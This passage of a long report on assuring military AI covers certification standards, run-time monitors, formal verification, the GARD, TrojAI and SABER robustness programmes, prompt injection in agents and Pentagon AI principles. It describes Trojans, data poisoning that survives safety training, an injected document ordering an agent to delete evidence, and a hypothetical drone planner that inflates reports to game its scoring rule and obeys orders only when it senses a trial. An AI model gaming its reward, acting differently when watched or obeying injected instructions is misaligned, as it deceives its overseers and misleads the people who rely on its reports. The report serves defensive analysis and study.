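| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A death counts as catastrophic, and so does a loss of $10 million. If a drone has a one in 10,000 chance of falling on a soldier during its service life, the risk counts as serious. The programme has to reduce that risk as far as practicable, and a sufficiently senior official has to accept the remaining risk.

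The matrix needs a probability, which engineers can't measure for software. MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. It uses this and severity, but not the software's accuracy, to set how much analysis and testing the software needs. If a misidentified lorry could lead to a death, a recogniser that only informs an analyst gets the third of five levels of rigour. The same recogniser gets the most demanding level if it can release a weapon by itself.

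An assurance case can combine all of this evidence into one argument. British defence relies heavily on such cases, but they can be badly flawed. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it riddled with errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Auditors may not catch such problems. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which favours assurance cases for AI, reports difficulty in finding objective acceptance criteria that would lead any two auditors to the same verdict on the same case.

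### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose a certifier applies these methods to the drone's target recogniser:

1. Hazard severity. This still works. What happens if the drone reports a lorry as a launcher depends on who acts on the report, and not on how the recogniser works.
2. High-level requirements. These partly work. The army can say which vehicles the recogniser must find, in what weather and how reliably.
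3. Low-level requirements. These fail, because the developers used training photographs instead.
4. Tracing. This fails too. The recogniser's program multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour depends on millions of learned weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement.
5. Code review. A reviewer can confirm that the multiplication is correct, but can't look at a weight and call it a mistake.
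6. Structural coverage. The test is easy to pass and means little. The program takes much the same route for every photograph, so one photograph can exercise nearly every statement.
7. Tests written from requirements. These still work, but only as a sample of behaviour, and sampling runs into the three billion hours.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that found "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also argues that neural networks break the rule that the same input must always give the same output. That is an overstatement for an image recogniser with fixed weights. Engineers can normally repeat a test on it and get the same answer, but they have no reason to expect the right answer on the next photograph.

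The Ministry of Defence accepts much of this in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on AI. JSP 936 acknowledges that machine learning often loses traceability in both directions at the low-level requirements. Developers must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. This is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than code that a reviewer can read.

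### A simple monitor that can take over

Engineers can also leave the network unproven and limit what it can do. Run-time assurance pairs a complicated controller with a simple backup and a monitor that switches to the backup if the system is about to leave a region that engineers know to be safe. The monitor and the backup are ordinary software, so engineers can develop them under the full DO-178C rules.

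American F-16 fighters have a computer that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. It works whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at the wrong instrument, because it only needs to predict the flight path.

Suppose the drone must never cross the border. It flies at 30 metres per second, and the monitor checks its position twice a second, so it can travel 15 metres between checks. In a 30-degree bank its turning radius is v² / (g tan 30°), or about 159 metres. If it's flying straight at the border, the monitor must be set to trigger the backup's turn at least 174 metres away. The engineers might set the trigger at 250 metres to allow for wind and position errors.

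This would stop the planning agent from crossing the border in fog. It would also stop a planner that had learned the wrong objective and tried to cross, even if nobody had discovered that objective. The method can't catch inflated reports, because the monitor would have to determine whether a shape on the ground is a launcher, which is the problem that required a neural network. An enemy who can falsify the drone's position can also exploit the monitor to make the backup take over whenever he likes.

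DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which started in 2017, developed run-time assurance and other methods for aircraft and vehicles with learned components. Its goal was to continue assurance during operation, with monitors adding new evidence to the assurance case. One of its main test cases was a Boeing neural network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. Daniel Fremont and colleagues (2020) ran the network in a flight simulator and searched automatically for conditions that made it fail. Under some of these conditions, the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining the network on such cases eliminated several kinds of failure. Darren Cofer and colleagues (2020) put monitors and a safety architecture around the same kind of network and showed that the system could stay safe even when the network was faulty.

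These are useful results for a task with a clear definition of success. An engineer can measure how far a taxiing aircraft is from a painted line, and the aircraft can stop. Engineers have no such measure for a drone in flight that is looking for hidden launchers, and it may not be safe for the drone to stop in mid-air.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program obeys a rule for every possible input in some range. For neural networks, researchers have worked mostly with collision-avoidance systems, which have few inputs and clear rules. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove that small networks obeyed such rules. They tried it with ten rules on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. One rule required the network's score for "clear of conflict" to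 stay within a set limit when the other aircraft was far away and much slower.

Each node in these networks outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. Once the pattern of active and inactive nodes is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can easily check whether any input breaks the rule. But each ACAS Xu network had 300 such nodes, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids checking most of them, but the problem remains hard in the worst case. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers exact methods of this kind impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Newer methods can handle larger networks by approximating, although a comparison of tools for collision avoidance found none that was both complete and able to scale.

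Proving ten rules also leaves most of a network's advice unchecked. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) checks all of it for simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system. The original system is a huge table of the best advice for each situation. Even after engineers cut it to about 1/180 of its size, the horizontal table took more than two gigabytes, but recent flight computers have about half a gigabyte of memory. The German Aerospace Center team trained a network to reproduce the table and ran it on every entry. The better designs got at least 97 per cent right. The team stored the correct answers for the rest in a small second table, which the flight computer checks before using the network.

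The result is exactly right at every point in the table. That alone doesn't guarantee anything about situations between the points, and the tables for the full system could be up to 10,000 times larger. But a certifier could accept the argument, because it doesn't depend on trusting the network. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler made the related point that formal verification of ordinary flight computers is practical only if engineers design the system for it.

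The method needs a complete list of right answers, though, and no such list exists for the recogniser. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white photographs of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most are noise, and nobody can list all the others that show a launcher.

### What regulators now accept

EASA has added a second V to the traditional V-shaped development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The resulting W-shaped process adds stages for managing data, training the model and checking what it learned. Applicants must put limits on how much worse the model could perform on new data and show that it is stable across the conditions of its intended use, including edge cases. Christensen and colleagues note that the joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft, AS6983,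 was still forthcoming in August 2026. They cite work showing that machine learning can fit existing processes up to level C for some uses, such as reading runway signs, but the standard methods are not enough for levels A and B.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, covers everything from office software to weapons. It requires developers to keep separate data for independent verification, show that the system behaves safely outside its intended conditions, and retest existing behaviour after each update. If the difficulties of assurance create too much risk, the ministry must not adopt AI for that purpose, though the directive sets no threshold for that risk.

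Two of its other provisions make approval easier. Some systems may tolerate wrong outputs as long as the overall result is acceptable. Where AI replaces a person or an older machine, developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. But a comparison of averages can mislead. Suppose analysts miss 10 per cent of launchers, more or less at random, and the recogniser misses 5 per cent, nearly all in fog. The recogniser is better on average, but an enemy who notices the pattern will move his launchers in fog.

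The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence. Procurement has been slower to change. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, so AI projects inherit assumptions made for hardware.

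### The dispute over weaker safety terms

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to lower standards of this sort. In their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the established terms but removing what made them strict.

The rules for safety-critical software begin with thresholds for acceptable risk. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, held that in a democracy engineers estimate risks and the public, through its institutions, decides which to accept. Industry expresses such decisions as numbers. Under one common scale, a safety function at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A safety case is the argument that a particular system, in a particular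 use, meets the threshold.

Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies work in the wrong order. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to set a target for robustness, when the target should come first. Other companies make claims, such as that a model will not autonomously try to undermine safety measures, without giving a number or defining "undermine". The paper compares general benchmarks to certifying a "generic" vehicle without asking whether it will fly or drive. It also rejects human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do. If that is right, JSP 936's comparison with the system being replaced is unsound for many uses.

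The paper's criticism of undefined claims is strong. Showing by testing alone that a model undermines safety measures at most once in 10,000 opportunities would take about 30,000 clean trials at 95 per cent confidence, and the trials would have to resemble real opportunities. A company that gives no number avoids having to provide such evidence. The paper is less convincing when it treats numerical thresholds as the main thing AI developers lack. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software either, and MIL-STD-882E replaces the probability of software failure with a measure of how much control the software has. The older standards instead rely on a specific use, detailed requirements and code that reviewers can trace. AI developers can't supply traceable code of this kind for a large model.

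In the framework described earlier, Kapusta and colleagues at the Defense Department and MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, argue for a lighter method. A team builds an assurance case and keeps checking its claims after the system is fielded. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests to use, and it leaves existing safety and security reviews in place. The team can save time by reusing evidence from those reviews.

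The paper also argues that separate reviews miss dangers that fall between them. Penetration testers may look for familiar software flaws in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve it even though a painted patch could make it move dangerously. An assurance case covering the whole system would make the gap easier to notice.

But this flexibility also lets developers set the protocol for accepting their own case, so an optimistic team could choose weak claims and meet all of them. Khlaaf and Myers West would want someone else to set the threshold, and the framework doesn't prevent that. A service could fix the acceptable risk in advance and let the team decide how to argue that its system met that limit. This would keep most of the framework's speed.

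### Wrong requirements and wrong goals

Nancy Leveson, who co-authored the 27-version experiment and is now at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, with the code working as specified. She proposes analysing the hazards of the whole system, including the people in it, and deriving the requirements from that analysis. Her argument gives reason to doubt alignment researchers' occasional complaint that certification checks whether a system meets its requirements but never whether it has the right goals.

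The Boeing 737 MAX is a later example. Its MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. In 2018 and 2019 false readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes. The software met its requirements. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That classification allowed a design that relied on one sensor.

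So certification does deal with objectives, at least written ones, and sometimes gets them wrong. The drone's scoring rule is one. An engineer who asked what would happen if the planner reported every doubtful shape as a launcher would see that the rule rewarded false reports, and could correct it before training began. JSP 936 requires a hazard analysis for AI, and if safety engineers applied it to the scoring rule as well as the hardware, they would have a good chance of catching the inflated reports, the same mistake alignment researchers would be looking for.

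A planner can also learn an objective that nobody wrote down. Suppose the engineers corrected the scoring rule, but the planner still learned to follow its orders only when it saw signs of a trial. Reviewing the requirements wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would now be correct. In ordinary software, tracing code to requirements and measuring structural coverage might expose such behaviour, since no requirement would account for the extra code. A certifier has no comparable way to identify which of the planner's weights serve no requirement.

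## Adversarial robustness and the research programmes built on it

A certifier can't tell from inspecting an AI planner's weights whether an enemy has tampered with them. Defence researchers treat this danger as part of adversarial robustness. American agencies have run three large programmes on it since 2019, and each started from a different assumption about what an enemy can access.

### A contest over the worst permitted input

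Researchers usually describe robustness to manipulated inputs as a contest. The defender moves first and chooses the model. The attacker then picks the worst input that the rules allow. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT gave the contest its standard form in 2017:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and f(x; θ) is the answer that a model with those weights gives for x.
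- δ is the attacker's change to the input. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than 3 per cent of its range.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets further from y.
- E is the average over the inputs the system is likely to meet.

In the inner part, the attacker makes the loss as large as S permits. In the outer part, the defender looks for weights that keep the average of those worst losses small. Adversarial training adds the inner part to ordinary training by attacking the model at every step and training it on the altered pictures.

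A toy recogniser shows why worst-case changes to an image do so much more damage than random ones. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. One photograph of a launcher scores +2. An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, to −1, and the recogniser no longer reports a launcher. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by only about 0.03. An army could therefore test the recogniser on noisy pictures for years without finding an error that an enemy can produce on demand.

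### What the enemy can reach

Evasion changes the input to a trained model, as the painted patch does. Poisoning changes the training data so that the model learns something false. A Trojan is hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger, such as the yellow square that makes the recogniser report empty ground. Attackers usually plant Trojans by poisoning, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks that edit the weights or the network's design directly. It cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.1 per cent of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training.

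In model theft, the enemy copies the model's weights or queries it enough times to train an imitation. Theft alone doesn't make the drone misread anything, but it lets the enemy test patches privately on the copy until one works. Patches that fool the copy often fool the original too.

### A guarantee with a radius

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since a cleverer attacker may find a change that the training missed. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to get one for image classifiers with randomised smoothing. The method wraps an existing recogniser in a simple procedure:

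1. Add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Record the recogniser's label for the noisy copy.
3. Repeat many times and report the most common label.

Let p be the probability that the recogniser calls a noisy copy a launcher. When an attacker changes the photograph by δ, the noisy copies scatter around a slightly different picture, but the old and new copies largely overlap, so p can't fall far. At worst it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, Φ⁻¹ reverses it, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. "Launcher" stays the most common label while that probability is above one half, which holds whenever

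‖δ‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.64. No attack within that distance can change the label.

Testers have to estimate p by sampling, and the zero-failure formula from weapons testing applies again. They need 66 noisy copies without a mistake to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.9. Even 100,000 copies without a mistake would raise the radius only to about 1.9.

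In a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.0064 to every pixel, which is less than two of 256 shades. A painted patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each pixel by 0.5 has a size of 0.5 × √400 = 10, about sixteen times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover the patch on the launcher's roof. Other researchers have developed guarantees for small patches, but each guarantee covers only the kind of change it was designed for.

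The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the recogniser confidently mistakes a launcher in fog for a lorry, smoothing will certify "lorry". Smoothing doesn't help against a Trojan whose trigger is larger than the radius either. Adding more noise would enlarge the radius, but it would also hide the details that the recogniser needs to tell one vehicle from another.

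### GARD and the manipulated input

In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA announced a four-year programme to find broader defences. It praised adversarial training for working against any attack within a chosen limit, but objected that the method was slow and that attackers could defeat it with other kinds of changes.

GARD covered attackers who manipulate a model's inputs during use or poison its training data. An attacker might know every weight, might only be able to send the model queries, or might know almost nothing about it. DARPA wanted teams to defend against stickers and other physical changes as well, because most earlier research had altered digital image files. The programme excluded data theft, ordinary cybersecurity and robustness to random noise. It also excluded military systems and data because it was basic research.

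Some teams worked on theory and defences, and another built the testbed. No organisation could do both, which kept the people who designed the defences from also designing the tests. The scenarios began with single sensors, moved on to several cameras or microphones, and ended with combinations such as sound and video.

DARPA scored defences with four accuracy figures. N is the accuracy with no attack, P the accuracy under attack with no defence, B the accuracy under attack with an older defence, and M the accuracy under attack with the new one. Two ratios followed:

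- Recovery = (M − P) / (N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores.
- Improvement = (M − P) / (B − P), the new defence's gain divided by the older one's.

Suppose an attack cuts the accuracy of the drone's recogniser from 95 per cent to 15. An older defence raises it to 35 per cent, and a new one raises it to 75. The new defence regains 60 of the 80 points lost, so recovery is 0.75. The older defence regains only 20, so improvement is 60/20, or 3. These results would meet the second phase's requirements for images but not the third's, which would need accuracy above 91 per cent.

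| Phase | Recovery must exceed | Improvement, images | Improvement, sound and video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The last figure for sound and video is odd. If an attack lowers accuracy by 80 points, a defence that restores all 80 is a hundred times better than the older one only if the older one restored less than one point. DARPA could reach that target only where existing defences were almost useless, and in 2019 it may have thought they were.

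A bigger weakness is that both ratios depend on which attacks the testers try. GARD's researchers were to use published attacks and were not allowed to develop new ones, although the testbed team would add attacks as they appeared and adapt them to each scenario. A defence could score 0.95 and then fail against an attack published a year later.

GARD's lasting products are tools. The programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists Armory, which runs repeatable tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences; and a set of photographs for testing printed patches in real scenes. The page gives no final scores against the programme's targets. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of the tools to CDAO. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had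 built state-of-the-art defences. That claim compares them with the alternatives and doesn't show how well they would work against a determined enemy. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when it was wrapping up.

### TrojAI and the model from a stranger

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, was concerned about risks from model suppliers. Its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, studied how an agency that receives a finished model from someone else can decide whether it contains a Trojan. The agency can inspect the weights and run the model, but it has little or no access to the training data or training process. After an extension in 2022, the researchers also tried to remove the Trojans they found.

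NIST and other test partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans, to test programs that detect Trojans. The models classified images, found objects, analysed text, played simple games and looked for malicious software. Research teams practised on some labelled models and then submitted a program, which NIST ran on other models on a computer without internet access. The teams never saw these other models, because IARPA wanted automatic detection and a person could have worked out the answers by studying the models' outputs.

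The teams mostly relied on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would set off hidden behaviour. For the drone's recogniser, a detector could look for the smallest pattern that makes it label every vehicle "empty ground", then do the same for "bus", "lorry" and the other labels. A label is suspicious if a small yellow square is enough to produce it while every other label requires repainting half the picture.

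Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had similar clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI, and a detector for image models needed a lot of new work before it was useful on text. NIST likewise warns that a score on its public leaderboard applies to one dataset and doesn't indicate a detector's general quality.

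Scores from a test set in which half the models have Trojans are also too optimistic if read as forecasts of how detectors will perform in use. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of Trojans and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models. In the test set, nine in ten of its alarms are correct. If an agency buys models of which one in a thousand has a Trojan, fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be correct, and staff may soon learn to ignore the alarms.

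Three of the closing findings are discouraging:

- Removal remains unsolved. The teams could weaken a Trojan, but nobody could be certain that the repaired model was clean.
- Models develop similar weaknesses without any attacker. A model that has always seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise the cow, and an enemy can exploit that shortcut as if he had planted it. This makes it harder to tell sabotage from poor training, though the report adds that some detection methods can help to find such flaws.
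- Large language models are a "security crisis". There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The report calls traditional detection obsolete for them.

The programme was large, but its evidence on language models is limited. The three rounds on large language models used 194 models, about 1 per cent of the total. In one successful experiment, testers took 40 of these models with Trojans and trained a probe for each Trojan. A probe is a simple test on the model's internal activity that detects whether the hidden behaviour is about to occur. The median probe scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was mostly present by the fourth of 32 layers.

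But the testers needed examples containing the trigger to train the probe, and an agency checking a suspect model wouldn't have them. The probes also worked better on some Trojans than others. They averaged 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the attacker's phrase immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the phrase could come anywhere later. A separate attempt to find a Trojan without labelled examples split one poisoned model's activity into thousands of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive. It is harder to say whether methods like these could also find misaligned goals, which nobody planted and which have no known trigger.

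### SABER and the machine in the field

GARD and TrojAI mostly studied models on computers. An enemy in a war would face a whole machine, with cameras, radio links, stored data and people watching it. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer who manages SABER for DARPA, said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". DARPA's *SABER* says the risks to battlefield AI are largely unknown because nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings.

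SABER is meant to build a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points where the team could attack, from the landscape that supplies the training data to the feed that reaches the finished model. The team may combine physical objects, cyber attacks, electronic warfare and manipulated inputs, but the attack must affect the AI, so jamming a radio for its own sake doesn't count.

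The first exercise involves a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain, and the second involves a drone that must complete reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control. Each lasts nine months, with field experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The team will get different amounts of information about its targets, from full access to almost none, so that DARPA can see how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

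Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C).

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. The aim is to raise R above its starting value by 10, 20 and then 40 per cent in successive experiments.

Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and the attack slows it to 12, so P is 0.6. Let T and C both be 0.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then R is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.82. The team could gain the full 40 per cent by cutting time and cost by about 63 per cent while the vehicle still averaged 12 kilometres an hour. That would be a real gain for an attacker, since cheap attacks are easier to repeat. It also means that a rising R needn't show that anyone has found a more damaging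 weakness. (For the drone, the slides give the mission failure rate as the figure under attack. Used literally, it would lower the team's score as its attacks improved, so DARPA presumably intends the success rate.)

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), SABER will pass its findings to the people who run the vehicles and drones, but making those machines more robust is outside its scope. The programme also excludes language models and concentrates on the smaller models that recognise and classify things. Bastian says this is because industry already tests language models and pays little attention to older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield.

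DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract under the programme in May 2026, so results are probably still some way off. DOT&E is one intended user of those results, but after the 2025 cuts it may have too few people to take over a red team.

### Defences that did not last

GARD's reliance on published attacks looks risky given how quickly researchers broke earlier defences. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation, a way of training one network on another's answers, cut the success of an attack from 95 per cent to under 1 per cent. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley broke that defence within a year. In 2017 they got past ten methods for detecting manipulated images.

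The following year Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Attackers usually find a harmful change by calculating which way to push each pixel. Seven of the defences worked mainly by disrupting this calculation, for example by rounding pixel values or adding random steps, but the harmful changes still existed. The researchers replaced the disruptive step with a smoother approximation and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen defences in 2020.

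Most of these defences failed for much the same reason. Their inventors tested them against existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about a defence will design a new attack against it. In terms of the min-max objective, the inventors had treated the loss caused by an old attack as the maximum loss an attacker could cause.

Adversarial training has held up much better. On a standard set of tiny colour pictures, Madry's group reached about 46 per cent accuracy against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had reached about 74 per cent, using much more data and computing. That is progress, but changes a person would barely notice can still make the model misclassify about a quarter of the pictures.

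### Language models and agents in 2025 and 2026

The contest is harder to define for language. An image defence can limit how much each pixel changes, but nobody has a good measure of how much one sentence differs from another, and an attacker can usually write anything. Agents, language models that use tools such as email and web browsers, add the problem of prompt injection. Suppose an agent at headquarters summarises captured documents. If the enemy leaves behind a document containing an instruction to delete all mention of launchers, the agent may follow it as if an officer had given the order.

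Researchers have continued to break published defences. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and against prompts that get round a model's rules. Attackers' reported success rates had been near zero for most of these defences, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

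Measured robustness depends partly on how researchers define a successful attack. *AgentDojo*, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks, compares the final state of the simulated accounts with the correct one. *PromptArmor* (2025), which uses AgentDojo to test a defence, counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes every step of the planted task. If that task were to look up a secret file and send it, an agent that looked up the file but failed to send it would count as a successful defence.

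Low attack success rates can also hide disruption to ordinary work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) rebuilt a published guard from its description because the code was unavailable. Attacks succeeded in 3.4 per cent of 949 cases. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the guard intervened in 18, adding over two seconds on average each time. The sample is small, the system is a reconstruction, and an intervention doesn't necessarily spoil the task, but users may well switch off a guard that interrupts most of their normal work. A 3.4 per cent success rate is also not very low if an enemy can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a hundred would give him about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

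A more promising approach is to assume that the model will be fooled and limit what it can do as a result. In CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model plans from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted documents but can't use tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses. This software resembles the monitor that keeps the drone from crossing a border. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of *AgentDojo* tasks with its guarantees in force, against 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. It can prevent the agent from emailing a secret to an enemy, but it can't correct a summary based on a false document.

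Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view in December 2025. It warned that prompt injection may never be eliminated, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they read. It advised developers to limit the damage.

### An outside enemy and a known right answer

All of this work assumes an enemy who is separate from the system and has limited means. In the min-max objective, the limit is S. For a painted patch, it depends on the size of the roof and what paint can do, and for a Trojan, on how much of the training data or the model a supplier can alter. Without a limit the attacker always wins, since he could replace the photograph of a launcher with one of a bus. The weaker the limit, the less a defender can guarantee, which is a large part of why agents that read anything anyone sends them are hard to defend. An AI system that is itself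 the source of danger doesn't fit the assumption of a separate enemy, because the system is what the defender is supposed to choose.

The other assumption is that the correct answer, y, is known. GARD's testers knew what each picture showed. IARPA's testers knew which models had Trojans because they had put them there, and SABER's testers know where the vehicle is supposed to go. Nobody has such an answer for the drone's planning agent, because nobody can say which of a thousand possible routes was best or what the drone would have found on the others.

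Engineers have to substitute something for y, and for the planner they used its flawed scoring rule. A planner trained to be perfectly robust under that rule would keep inflating its reports even if an enemy jammed its sensors to make it stop.

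## Trustworthy, responsible and governable AI in defence policy

The Pentagon requires that forces be able to switch off a misbehaving AI system, whether or not an enemy caused the problem. This rule comes from five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. According to CDAO's *Responsible AI*, the department was the first military to adopt such principles for operations.

### The Pentagon's five principles

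In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon's outside advisers on technology, the Defense Innovation Board, then spent about 15 months drafting principles. The department adopted five, with some changes:

- Responsible. People must use appropriate judgement and care, and they remain responsible for the AI they build and use. This is a duty of officers and engineers, so no test of the drone can show that they have met it.
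- Equitable. The department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Testers might check whether the recogniser mistakes one region's farm lorries for launchers more often than another's.
- Traceable. The relevant staff must understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and the methods, data sources and documents must be open to audit. This is much less than the tracing of every requirement to code that aircraft certifiers expect.
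- Reliable. A system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. The principle sets no failure rate.
- Governable. Engineers must design a system to do its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to let the department disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour.

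The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias, but the department promised only to "minimize" it. The board's draft of the last principle also mentioned "escalatory" behaviour and allowed for either human or automated shutdown. The department dropped both phrases, so its version leaves open who or what has to stop the system.

### Tenets, allies and NIST

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued a memo that turned the principles into a programme called Responsible AI. It has six tenets:

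- Governance: oversight and accountability across the department.
- Warfighter trust: training for troops, and testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk from design to disposal.
- Requirements validation: Responsible AI in the written requirements for each system.
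- Ecosystem: cooperation with allies, universities and industry.
- Workforce: recruiting and training people who can do all this.

These mostly describe an organisation rather than a machine. The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided them into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. According to the copy on StratML, an online archive of official plans, its governance goals include a clear way for users and developers to report concerns.

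Other bodies used similar terms. NATO published six AI principles in 2021, the British Ministry of Defence published five in 2022, and NIST listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary risk framework of 2023.

| Subject | Pentagon | NATO | Ministry of Defence | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers for it | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility | Accountable and transparent |
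| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Understanding it | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding | Explainable and interpretable |
| Dependable performance | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Stopping it | Governable | Governability | Under responsibility | Under safe |
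| Found only here | – | Lawfulness | Human-centricity | Privacy-enhanced |

In an article carried by AETC, the US Air Force's training command, Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, said the close resemblance between NATO's list and the American one was "not an accident". The British list requires clearly defined means of human control, which could be an off switch or an officer who approves each flight plan. It has no separate word for switching a system off.

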